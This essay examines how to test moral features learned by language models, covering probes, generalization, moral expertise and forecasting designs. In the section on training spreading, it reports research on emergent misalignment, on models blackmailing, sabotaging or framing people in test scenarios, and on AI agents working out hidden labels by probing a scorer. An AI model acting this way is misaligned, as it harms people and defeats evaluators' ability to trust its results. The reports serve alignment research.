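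In *Future-proof ethics*, Karnofsky (2022) asks how we can reliably make ethical decisions that will look better after a great deal of moral progress. He considers whether it would help to combine utilitarianism with concern for every being that can feel pleasure or suffering. Some readers objected that they don't care how future generations will judge them, and Karnofsky addresses that objection in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*. We need a moral standard to tell whether a change in moral views is progress.

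One way to avoid this circularity is to choose the standard beforehand. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress as better performance on a fixed moral objective, and explicitly distinguishes this from convergence on a uniquely correct morality. If the objective is to reduce suffering, for example, we can ask whether a society did better at it in 1900 than in 1800. But this doesn't establish the conclusion that MacAskill and Huemer wanted, because meeting an objective doesn't show that the objective is right.

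Huemer has a reason for trusting liberal values that doesn't depend on their popularity. Bias tends to make people favor their own relatives, group and country. Liberal values require the opposite, so they don't look like products of that kind of bias. This is probably the best part of his case, but it is weaker than it seems, because equality is in the interest of people at the bottom of a hierarchy, who are usually the majority.

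This circularity matters less for some purposes than for others. We have reasons to think slavery is wrong besides the fact that most people now think so, and someone who is confident that it is wrong can fairly favor a theory that implied this in 1789. MacAskill addresses his argument to such people. It won't help against someone who doubts present morality as a whole, and it gives limited guidance about keeping hens in crowded sheds, where present opinion may be mistaken.

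MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that people get no empirical feedback when they make moral mistakes and can find them only by moral reflection. If so, we would also have to rely on moral reflection to score any comparison between Bentham and Kant. He also thinks it extremely likely that we accept some terrible practices as common sense, as people did in the past, so if we scored the two against present opinion, our standard would contain those errors.

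The moral opinion of the day has been a poor standard for judging earlier thinkers. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, when few governments were interested in controlling who had children. In 1925, many reformers approved of forced sterilization. A critic then who judged earlier thinkers by how well they anticipated current opinion, the same test that now makes Bentham look prescient, would have had good reason to list Galton among those ahead of their time.

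## Do learned moral features work on cases unlike their training data?

Comparing a moral feature with later opinion can take decades. Researchers can learn something sooner by testing the feature on cases unlike its training data.

A case can differ from the training data in several ways, and a feature that works under one kind of change may fail under another. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on short sentences about everyday thefts and kindnesses. To test it, she could retell one of the thefts as a passage from a novel, which changes only the wording. She could move to another moral domain, such as the treatment of animals. She could translate the sentences into Hindi, or ask about a place with different customs. She could also describe a case where values conflict, such as someone stealing medicine for a dying child, or pick a situation that arose only after the model's training ended.

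In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system trained on about 1.7 million human judgments. Its verdicts on everyday conduct usually matched people's, but users found that adding a phrase like "if it makes everybody happy" to the description of a terrible act could change the verdict from disapproval to approval.

### New wording

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, trained a probe to tell whether a moral question asks about a social rule or about consequences. The probe classified every new question correctly when the questions were built from the same templates as the training data. On 32 questions that Shi wrote by hand with new wording, it got 19 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A simple keyword search got 24 right.

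This probe detects how a question is framed. A second probe, closer to a moral feature, learned to tell whether the labeled answer was "acceptable" or "unacceptable". It too scored 100% on questions from familiar templates, although the model's own answers matched the labels only 61% of the time. The model may represent the labeled answer without using it, but the probe may also have picked up the labels from the way the questions were built.

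Reblitz-Richardson found that when the wording changes, a probe's direction can still rank moral text above neutral text even if its cutoff no longer separates them reliably. The study trained six probes on short, plain sentences, one probe for each concern in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It then tested them on narrative descriptions of dilemmas, each paired with a neutral text. For every concern, the direction gave the moral text the higher score in more than 95% of pairs. But when the probes had to classify each text by itself, those for authority and loyalty did little better than guessing.

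A probe can rank texts correctly and still misclassify them. Suppose it gives moral sentences a score of about 2 and neutral ones about −2, with a cutoff of 0. If narrative style adds 3 to every score, moral narratives score about 5 and neutral ones about 1. The order is still right, but the probe now classifies everything as moral. The researcher can move the cutoff to 3, but if she needs labeled narratives to find it, the probe's success on them is partly accommodation rather than prediction.

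The directions also depend on who wrote the sentences. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set from 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. For each concern, such as care, the cosine between the old direction and the new one was only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for *different* concerns were more alike than this when they all came from the original sentences, with an average cosine of 0.41 in a nearby layer of the same model. The second set has only five scenarios per concern, so its directions are noisy, which lowers their cosines with the old ones. Reblitz-Richardson emphasizes that all six cosines are positive, which suggests that the directions reflect the model and not just one dataset.

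Yu and colleagues tried a larger change, from short scenarios to real Reddit posts. They built directions for five moral concerns from about 200 scenarios each, then checked whether posts that people had labeled with a concern scored higher than others along its direction. In seven models that had only been pre-trained, all 35 combinations of model and concern had an AUC above 0.55. Guessing gives 0.5, so some may have done only slightly better than chance. Yu and colleagues also reported each direction's result at the layer where it separated the posts best, so this success is partly an accommodation too.

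Stronger evidence comes from Liga and colleagues, who used short phrases to find ten attention heads in each model that affect its moral answers. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier words. Liga and colleagues then tested these heads on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a 2020 dataset of human moral judgments. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

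### A new moral domain

Reblitz-Richardson's six moral directions suggest that no single direction serves every moral domain. Their average cosine was about 0.26, so only about 7% of one direction (0.26 squared) lies along another. They still overlap more than six probes for non-moral properties such as tense and topic, which were built in the same way and had an average cosine of 0.013. This overlap is a reason to expect some transfer between domains, but it doesn't measure transfer. That would require testing, for example, whether a probe trained on fairness works on cruelty without further training.

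Moral Foundations Theory also implies which domains should be closest. It groups care, fairness and liberty together because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity because they hold groups together. Reblitz-Richardson did not find these two groups in any layer, and care was most consistently paired with sanctity. However, there are only ten ways to divide six domains into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would arise by chance 10% of the time.

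Liga and colleagues tested transfer more directly and found a lot of it. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a word or so. Some pairs were moral, such as comforting and mocking a crying child, and others concerned prudence, manners, taste or evidence. When the phrases ended in "is morally", the ten heads' share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for the others, with a ratio of 1.00 and a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07. Without "morally", the ratio was 0.90.

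These heads transfer more widely than a moral feature needs to, since they also help produce the verdict that a mural is ugly. When the word "morally" was absent, they mattered just as much for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question. If they contributed to a negative verdict on the crowded hen shed, they might be responding to the hens' misfortune rather than to anything the company did.

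The models do distinguish moral matters from others. After seeing five examples, each model agreed with human annotators 81 to 92% of the time about which kind of standard was at stake. But interfering with the direction that carries this information weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models where Liga and colleagues tried this. Moral verdicts seem to depend mostly on mechanisms the models use to evaluate things of any kind, so success in a new moral domain may show only that those mechanisms are general.

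Researchers can intervene on a model to test whether a direction has effects outside the setting it came from. Yu and colleagues added their five directions to the hidden states of 14 models while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted almost in proportion to the amount added, and subtracting the direction shifted them the other way. The directions also affected answers to a questionnaire about general values and a question about political ideology. The shifts matched a link between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity that psychologists had already found in people.

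So a researcher who knew the psychology could have predicted how a direction built from short scenarios would change a model's political answers. That would be a real success, but the prediction would be about the model, not about whether the more conservative answers were better or worse. It might not hold for the next version of the model, because developers' later training made the response two to four times weaker in the Qwen models and about twenty times stronger in Mistral's.

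### Another language or culture

These tests used English text, so they give little indication of how well the features would work on Hindi or Arabic text. Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that training on mostly English text skews models toward the values of Western, educated populations, and that the skew may persist in multilingual settings.

Language and culture need separate tests because a feature could easily work across languages but not across cultures. Researchers can test whether the feature depends on English words by translating the hen shed sentence into Hindi and checking whether its score stays the same. They can then compare the score with what people in India think of the shed to test whether the feature matches moral views there.

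The second test is also limited because a feature that gives one verdict per scenario can't match two majorities that disagree. Suppose the American and Indian majorities agree on 80 of 100 scenarios and disagree on the other 20. A feature that always matches the American majority scores 100% in the United States and 80% in India. A researcher who calls the 80% a failure to generalize is treating Indian opinion as the standard for India, which is reasonable when the goal is to forecast opinion. But a realist who thinks the scenarios have the same correct answers everywhere would say that at least one majority is wrong about each of the 20, and the scores don't show which.

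The feature's verdicts could instead vary by country. It could then score 100% in both countries, but it would be tracking opinion.

### Dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also examined what happens inside a model when two moral concerns conflict. The study used 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of concerns. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe to separate the dilemmas from neutral text, then measured how closely the probe's direction could be reproduced by combining the directions for the two concerns.

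Two directions define a plane, and the measure is

S = (length of the dilemma direction's projection onto the plane)²,

where the dilemma direction has length 1. If the projection has length 0.34, S is about 0.12, meaning that the two concerns account for 12% of the dilemma direction. This is close to what Reblitz-Richardson found at the layer where each pair did best, with an average of 0.118. Planes built from two unrelated concerns gave 0.044, and a random direction would give about 0.001. So a dilemma about care and authority does draw on what the model learned about care and about authority, but only a little. Using all six concerns instead of two barely helped.

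The remaining 88% might represent the conflict itself, but it might also represent style, since the dilemmas were little stories and the original sentences were not. Reblitz-Richardson found evidence that it represents style. When Reblitz-Richardson compared all the directions, those for dilemmas formed a separate group from those for single concerns, but the separation disappeared when the comparison included only the part of each direction that the six moral directions could account for.

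In 14 of the 15 pairs, the two concerns contributed about equally to the dilemma direction. Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model represents the tension between them and has not yet resolved it. I don't think the result supports this, because the probes were trained to separate dilemmas from neutral text, a task that doesn't depend on whether the nurse did right. The model could represent a firm judgment about the nurse without the probes detecting it.

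Even with a probe trained on verdicts, someone would have to say which verdict is correct. Shi wrote ten pairs of questions, each pair about a single scenario, where the correct label for the question about a rule is the opposite of the label for the question about consequences. Adding the direction for this difference to the model's hidden states corrected some of its errors on the rule questions and left its answers to the consequence questions unchanged. This shows that the model can treat the two kinds of question differently. But the nurse has to decide whether the rule or the patient's pain matters more, and she can't learn that from either label.

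### Situations that arose after training

In January 2020, few people in London minded if a stranger stood close behind them in a line, but by April many thought it was wrong. A model trained on text up to 2019 could not have learned this new judgment from opinions in its training data. If a researcher gave the model no information about the pandemic, a wrong answer would show only that it didn't know about the virus. If she explained how the virus spreads, the model could reach the new judgment by applying an old principle, that we shouldn't expose others to serious danger without good reason. That would be useful evidence that it can apply the principle, though the facts she chose to mention might have made the answer obvious.

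The best-known benchmarks can't provide this kind of test for recent models because they are older than the models. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, used three that date from 2020 and 2021. On Moral Stories, which asks which of two actions is morally preferable, GPT-5 matched the labels 98.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B only 49.9%, no better than guessing. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks for a rating from "very bad" to "very good", GPT-5 and two other models matched the labels 50 to 57% of the time. GPT-5's high score on Moral Stories could reflect exposure to the scenarios during training, though the lower scores suggest that exposure isn't enough to produce a high score.

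Writing fresh test items reduces this risk but doesn't make the situations new. Liga and colleagues wrote their phrases after developers had trained the models, but people were judging those who mock crying children long before then.

### When training spreads

A learned moral concept includes how a model uses its moral features to act, and researchers have seen this behavior transfer in ways they didn't expect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model did things like give malicious advice or say that AI should enslave humans, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when they used the same code but changed the examples so that users asked for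 insecure code for a security class.

The model seems to have learned something broader than a coding habit. What it learned depended on whether the code would deceive someone, which is roughly what a person would consider when judging whether writing it was wrong. This suggests that the model connects different kinds of bad conduct, though the connection may be only that people condemn them all or that the same sort of fictional villain does them.

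In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that good conduct can also generalize. They tested models from the AI company Anthropic in fictional scenarios where a model could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and more such data reduced it to about 1%.

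A less similar dataset, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did best overall on a broader audit of misconduct. Documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped. Combined with stories about AIs behaving admirably, they reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

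These results do fairly well on novelty. Developers pre-trained the models before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the pre-training data can't have covered them. But Kutasov and colleagues used the scenarios to compare many versions of their datasets, so the lowest rates are partly an accommodation. The broader audit is better evidence. It showed that the obvious approach, training on close copies of the test, improved test scores without improving conduct elsewhere.

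The improvement could also depend on details that seem morally irrelevant. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A person who is honest only when called by her own name hasn't fully learned to be honest. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was partly abandoning the character it had learned in safety training and reverting to what it had learned from fiction about AIs.

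Other evidence is mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey makes these remarks to explain a change of research priorities and gives no experimental rate to compare with the others.

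The claims are compatible, because the successes come from the best of many methods, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Together they suggest that moral training can transfer to cases very unlike the training data, but that nobody can yet reliably predict when it will. Kutasov and colleagues offer a plausible rule, that teaching reasons works better than teaching actions alone, though they admit they don't fully understand why their methods work. If the rule correctly predicted which of several new datasets would produce transfer, that would be a novel success for a theory about training.

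### Whose answer is correct?

Scoring a verdict on a new case requires a label or standard, and in all these tests people supply it, sometimes with a language model's help.

| Study | What counted as correct |
|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | The intended categories of sentences that a language model generated from hand-written examples |
| Yu and colleagues | For the Reddit posts, the concerns that people saw in them |
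| Liga and colleagues | The version of each phrase that at least four of five annotators preferred |
| Huang and colleagues | The labels in existing benchmarks |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Conduct in line with Anthropic's standards |

Huang and colleagues asked six models to reason in steps about 100 scenarios. The models matched the labels 60.8% of the time when they could draw on any ethical theory, and 53.4% when they had to stick to one. The people who supplied the labels probably didn't rely on a single theory, so a model that does will tend to disagree with them, whether or not its theory is true. We therefore can't conclude from the lower figure that relying on one theory leads to worse moral judgments.

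Researchers also tend to remove the cases that would matter most for a moral discovery. Yu and colleagues kept only posts with confident labels. Reblitz-Richardson chose the psychologists' scenarios that people had classified most consistently. Liga and colleagues dropped 15 of their 242 rated pairs because the annotators' ratings didn't meet the agreed standard. This filtering is sensible for studying a model, since disputed labels are a poor way to measure its accuracy. But a feature that distinguished better from worse more accurately than most people do might show this on the disputed cases. If five annotators compared the crowded hen shed with a roomier one and split three to two over which was better, Liga and colleagues' rule would remove the pair.

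## How could success be checked without a moral answer key?

When five annotators split three to two over the crowded hen shed, they might want to ask someone with better moral judgment, but they would first have to work out who that is. Philosophers call this the credentials problem. Choosing a moral expert requires the ability to tell good moral advice from bad, and people who already have that ability don't need an expert.

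### Human experts have the same problem

Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, sets two conditions for playing the role of moral expert. The expert must know considerably more about right and wrong than ordinary people, who already know not to deceive or injure one another. Others must also have good reason to trust the expert's advice. A moral feature could meet only the first condition, sorting actions more accurately than any human does without giving anyone good reason to trust it. Cholbi also argues that experts must know the correct moral theory and use it to support their advice, but a probe's score of −1.5 comes with no theory.

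In *Sarah McGrath*, Pierson and Gibert ask the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath why moral experts are so hard to identify. She compares them with weather forecasters. Someone who knows no meteorology can check a forecast of rain by going outside. But the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard disagree about what we should do, and we can tell which of them is more reliable only by using our own moral judgment. Credentials don't help much. Singer once proposed that moral experts reason well, understand moral concepts, know the main theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. Many language models would meet these criteria. McGrath objects that the criteria would admit any undergraduate who paid attention in an ethics course, as well as professors who disagree with each other about everything.

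*Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) explains why the difficulty is more puzzling for someone who, like McGrath, believes in objective moral truths. We readily defer to physicists about facts that aren't obvious. If some moral facts aren't obvious either, some people should be better placed to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem just as normal. Yet it seems odd for a man who thinks eating meat is fine to give it up because his wife says it's wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that this is because we regard other people as our equals in moral judgment, and deferring to an equal is odd on any subject. If so, we need evidence that someone's moral judgment is better than ours before we defer to them.

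Sliwa (2012) points out in *In defense of moral testimony* that we often think we have such evidence. A friend may have no stake in a dispute that affects us, or may have had more practice in noticing unfairness. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, where experience teaches a doctor to tell signs of disease from harmless blotches. But there is no check on the friend's judgment as simple as the biopsy that can confirm the doctor's reading.

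McGrath offers a partial substitute. If you and I have often disagreed, and I have usually come around to your view after further thought, I have some reason to trust you where we disagree now. McGrath also thinks that ethics differs from weather forecasting only in degree, because unrest, for example, is some evidence that a society is unjust. Other philosophers look for feedback in the lives of people who took an adviser's advice. Still others reply that the demand for an independent check is too strong, because we have no such check on our own moral judgment either, and few of us conclude that we should distrust all of it. (McGrath's arguments do imply some distrust. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, notes that if they are right, people with controversial moral views should worry a fair amount about how many others reject them.)

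These replies don't supply an answer key, but they suggest ways of testing a moral feature without one.

### Waiting for later judgments

A researcher can forecast how opinion will change and then wait for the survey results. For each practice, she records the survey question, the country, the date and a probability in a file. She then publishes a hash of the file, a short string computed from its contents that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single character. Publishing the hash lets her keep the forecasts secret without letting her edit them unnoticed. She could still register fifty files and reveal only the best one, so she also needs a public registry that lists every file.

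This method tests a forecast of opinion. Treating success as evidence that the feature is *right* also requires assuming that later judgments tend to be better than earlier ones. McGrath's proposal suggests weakening that assumption by following the same people over time. Suppose the share of people who condemn crowded hen sheds rises from 40% to 52% in ten years. If 8 of those 12 points come from younger people replacing older ones, only the other 4 come from people who changed their minds and so could have reached the feature's verdict through further thought.

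People may adopt a new moral view without thinking about it much. McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that acceptance of same-sex couples seems to have grown in the 1990s partly because well-loved public figures came out. That change may well have been moral progress, but it didn't come from weighing arguments, so it is weaker evidence that the new view is better supported than the old one.

### Asking people who have talked it over

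The political scientist James Fishkin proposed deliberative polling in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it had more time and information. Organizers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants spend a weekend discussing the issues in small moderated groups and questioning experts from opposing sides, then take the survey again.

Opinions can change a lot in a weekend. In a series of polls in Texas in the late 1990s, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 2019 more than 500 American voters met to discuss five national issues. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became less enthusiastic about several ambitious spending programs.

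To test a moral feature, a researcher would register which way she expects each opinion to move, then compare the participants with a control group that takes both surveys but doesn't meet:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before).

If condemnation of the hen shed rises from 36% to 51% among participants and from 36% to 39% among controls, the effect is 15 − 3 = 12 points. The feature passes on this question if it classified the shed as wrong when most people did not.

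The result arrives in months instead of decades, and changes in prosperity or fashion affect both groups alike. But the method assumes that discussion improves people's judgment, and whether it does depends on how the discussion is run. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, researchers had liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate, like-minded groups. Both sides became more extreme. Mixed groups and balanced briefings reduce this risk, provided that whoever writes the briefings doesn't know the feature's forecasts.

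Good procedures can't correct for a view that every participant shares. A well-moderated weekend discussion among slaveholders in 1780 would have left out enslaved people, who knew the most about slavery. Hens can't take part in any discussion, so someone has to decide how to present their interests.

### Looking for consequences named in advance

Naturalist theories like Railton's and Boyd's imply that wrongdoing has measurable effects, such as unrest or failing cooperation. Supporters of these theories have to name the effects before they see the data, because afterward they could pick whichever ones fit.

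An experiment with advice would be easier to interpret than a study of mines or prisons. Suppose a mediator writes two possible settlements for each of 400 pairs of business partners in a dispute. A coin toss decides whether the mediator recommends the settlement with the higher feature score or the other one. A year later, the researcher counts how many pairs in each group are still working together. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be similar in other respects.

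Even so, good moral advice can make the person who takes it worse off. A partner who admits to overcharging customers may lose money and friends, so the researcher would also need to measure how the customers fared. The naturalist theory must specify in advance how much their gains count against his losses, which is a moral question. The test therefore assumes that the theory is correct and checks whether the feature predicts what the theory identifies with right action.

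If the forecasts fail, the problem could be in either the feature or the theory. To help tell which, the researcher can ask assistants to score each settlement by hand on whatever matters according to the theory, such as how well the settlement serves everyone's interests. If the assistants' scores predict which partnerships last and the feature's scores don't, the problem is probably in the feature. If neither set of scores predicts this, that is evidence against the theory.

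### Testing the method where the answer is known

Researchers can also test their method for extracting a concept from a model on a subject that has an answer key. They apply the method with the answers hidden, then check the results against the key. If the method works there, they have some reason to trust it in ethics.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a capable model can learn the right answers from a teacher that makes mistakes. They fine-tuned large OpenAI models on labels produced by much smaller ones, then measured the performance gap recovered (PGR):

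PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student that copied its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On standard language tasks with a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when its training also rewarded confidence in its own predictions. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Four of the 22 language datasets came from the ETHICS collection of moral judgments, but the published plots identify datasets only by number, so readers can't tell how well the method worked on those four.

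If people are imperfect moral teachers, a model might similarly learn what they were aiming at and leave out some of their mistakes. This has some support, since larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. But Burns and colleagues warn that a large model may have no ready-made way to imitate a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human behavior very well. A model that has read millions of moral opinions can easily imitate people's moral mistakes.

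Unsupervised elicitation does without a teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a few random labels and search for a complete set that fits together. Each set of labels gets the score

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can infer each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. Labeling two different answers to the same sum as correct, for example, would be a contradiction. On mathematical solutions and common misconceptions, training on the method's labels worked as well as training on the correct ones. On one task, guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, the method was 80% accurate, compared with 60% for people.

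Extraction can therefore outperform human judgment when a model has learned more about a subject than people can readily report. Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method was bound to fail, in which whichever poem mentioned the sun counted as the better one. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connects the sun with a poem's quality. If hardly any writer had considered the truth about hens, the method would probably miss it for the same reason.

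Coherence alone can't pick out moral truth either, because popular opinion and the moral teaching of a particular church are also fairly coherent. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account in which methods that optimize for coherence succeed when the pre-trained model is already a good approximation of the process that produced the data. What people write is a good guide to what they think is wrong, but the method was supposed to help us find out whether it is also a good guide to what *is* wrong.

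Later work has made the 2025 results look less secure. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods did nearly as well on some tasks. When they ran the original code on the task of choosing the better of two chatbot answers, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%. Without an answer key, nobody would know to stop at 75%. They also warn that such techniques may fail where people share a consistent and prominent belief that is wrong.

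In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report a stress test that revealed a similar weakness. They used statements from a fact-checking website, each labelled for truth and political leaning. Even when they asked for factual correctness, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by politics than by truth. In another test, they mixed mathematical solutions with claims about what governments ought to do, and the methods were about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues count this as overconfidence, although a moral realist might think some of those claims have definite answers. They also point out that failures like these can go unnoticed where no answer key exists.

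Repeated access to the answer key also causes problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 on one dataset, where two human researchers had reached 0.23 in a week. One of the agents' best methods also worked on mathematics and coding, but another failed on coding, and a third gave no clear improvement on a larger commercial model. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend testing methods found by such agents on entirely new data.

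The most informative factual tests for ethics use questions that most people get wrong. If a method learns from people's ordinary beliefs and still gets these questions right, it can separate truth from popularity in at least one subject. Applying the method to ethics assumes that models represent moral truth much as they represent factual truth. People who deny that there are moral truths will reject this assumption, and some moral realists may too.

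### A complete test on invented numbers

Suppose a researcher has a model whose training text ends in December 2026. She wants to know whether its moral feature predicts how opinion will change by 2037.

To check the method, she first trains a probe on ordinary people's answers to everyday factual questions, mistakes included. She then tests it on 100 questions that most people get wrong, while a colleague keeps the correct answers. She decides before the test to go on only if the probe gets at least 70 right, and it gets 74.

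**Keeping domains out.** She trains the moral probe on verdicts about everyday dealings between people, with nothing about animals, prisons or end-of-life care. She trains a second copy of the model on text with as much discussion of those subjects removed as she can manage. Some discussion will still get through, as it does with historical models.

Colleagues who haven't seen any of the scores choose 120 practices from the three domains, each with at least ten years of polling. The researcher ranks the practices by the feature's wrongness score, and again by how many people condemn them now. If a practice ranks higher on the first list than on the second, she gives a 70% probability that condemnation of it will have grown by 2037, and otherwise 30%.

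She applies the same procedure to three rival features, one tracking what most people approve of, one tracking how unpleasant a text is, and one tracking the opinions of judges, professors and newspaper editors. She also adds two simple rules as rivals. The first extends each opinion's past trend, and the second predicts that every opinion will move in a liberal direction.

**Choosing a score.** She uses the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if condemnation grew and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they forecast 70% and 0.30 if they forecast 100%.

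The researcher registers the model, probes, questions, forecasts and standards for success so that she can't change them later, and arranges for an outside group to score the forecasts once.

In 2037 the results come in. The feature and the trend rule gave the same forecast for 80 practices and opposite forecasts for the other 40.

| Forecaster | Right, of the 80 | Right, of the 40 | Brier score |
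|---|---|---|---|
| Moral feature | 60 | 29 | 0.193 |
| Elite opinion | 55 | 24 | 0.227 |
| Liberal direction | 58 | 20 | 0.230 |
| Past trend | 60 | 11 | 0.253 |
| Unpleasantness | 46 | 19 | 0.273 |
| Popularity | 48 | 15 | 0.280 |

The 40 practices matter most because they are where the feature could have beaten the trend. She had set the pass mark at 27 correct forecasts, which coin tosses would reach about 2% of the time, and the feature got 29. She had also required the feature to beat every other rival on the practices where their forecasts differed, by a margin that luck would produce no more than 5% of the time. The closest rival, elite opinion, differed from the feature on 26 practices. The feature was right on 18 of those, a result that luck would match or exceed about 4% of the time.

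These calculations assume that opinions about different practices change independently. A prison scandal could shift dozens of opinions at once, so she had also required the feature to be right more often than wrong within each domain. Among the 40 practices, it was right on 10 of 13 involving animals, 10 of 14 involving prisons and 9 of 13 involving end-of-life care.

The filtered copy of the model got 27 of the same 40 right, so most of the success doesn't seem to depend on exposure to other people's opinions about these practices. In 2027 she had also run deliberative polls on 30 of the 120 practices. The feature correctly predicted which way discussion would move opinion on 21 of them. Guessing would do at least that well about 2% of the time.

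Other results would have supported different conclusions.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The factual check fails | The method recovers common beliefs, including false ones |
| A simple rule does as well as the feature | The feature adds nothing to a cheap forecast |
| Elite opinion does as well | The feature tracks the views of influential people, which others adopt later |
| The full model passes and the filtered copy fails | The model learned the answers from people who already held the later view |
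| The feature predicts opinion in 2037 but not the deliberative polls | It tracks something other than information and discussion, such as rising incomes |
| The feature predicts the deliberative polls but not opinion in 2037 | It tracks what informed people think, and the wider public did not follow |

If a feature trained on everyday conduct passed every test, that would show it can predict how people's views on quite different subjects will change with reflection and time. A realist who thinks that reflection usually leads toward the truth could fairly count this in the feature's favor, though the results wouldn't show whether the feature tracks what is true or what people find persuasive.

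A failure has to count against the feature. If it gets 19 of the 40 right by the registered deadline, the researcher is committed to giving up the claim that it anticipates moral change, at least until it passes a new test. Opinion could still catch up with the feature by 2060, but she could say that about any feature, including one that scores practices at random.

### Does every check end in human judgment?

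A critic can object that every stage depends on human judgment. People answer the surveys, take part in the discussions, and decide which consequences matter. Even the factual check helps only if someone judges that ethics is similar enough to the subjects the check covers. If human moral judgment is badly wrong, all four methods could pass a feature that shares its errors.

But science also depends on people's judgment. Someone had to look at Arago's white spot, and pathologists have to decide which cells are cancerous. Scientists have sometimes had to test their instruments without an answer key. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault wanted to know which kind of thermometer was most accurate, but he could find the true temperature only by using a thermometer. So he checked whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different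 kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when he varied the density of the air.

A researcher can do something similar by training moral features on different models, with labels from different groups of people. If the features give different results for the hen shed, at least one of them is wrong or they are measuring different things. Agreement would be less informative than it was for Regnault, because he could change the glass and the gas separately, while the models would probably share much of their training text.

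The two cases also differ in how easily people with rival theories can agree on the result. Most of Fresnel's peers expected no bright spot, but they could see it as well as his supporters could. A utilitarian and a Kantian may disagree about whether a surgeon was wrong to kill one patient to save five, because their theories affect their verdicts. People agree about many simple moral cases, such as setting a cat on fire for fun, but a feature gains little credit for getting those right.

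Physicists eventually found an independent check on thermometers. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature using the theory of heat engines, and experiments showed that air thermometers came close to his scale. The same theory limits how much work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, and even an engineer who rejects the theory can't build an engine that exceeds the limit. A naturalist theory of ethics might one day connect moral judgments to other facts in a similar way. But as with the mine owner and the strikes, someone could accept all of its predictions and still deny that they were about right and wrong.
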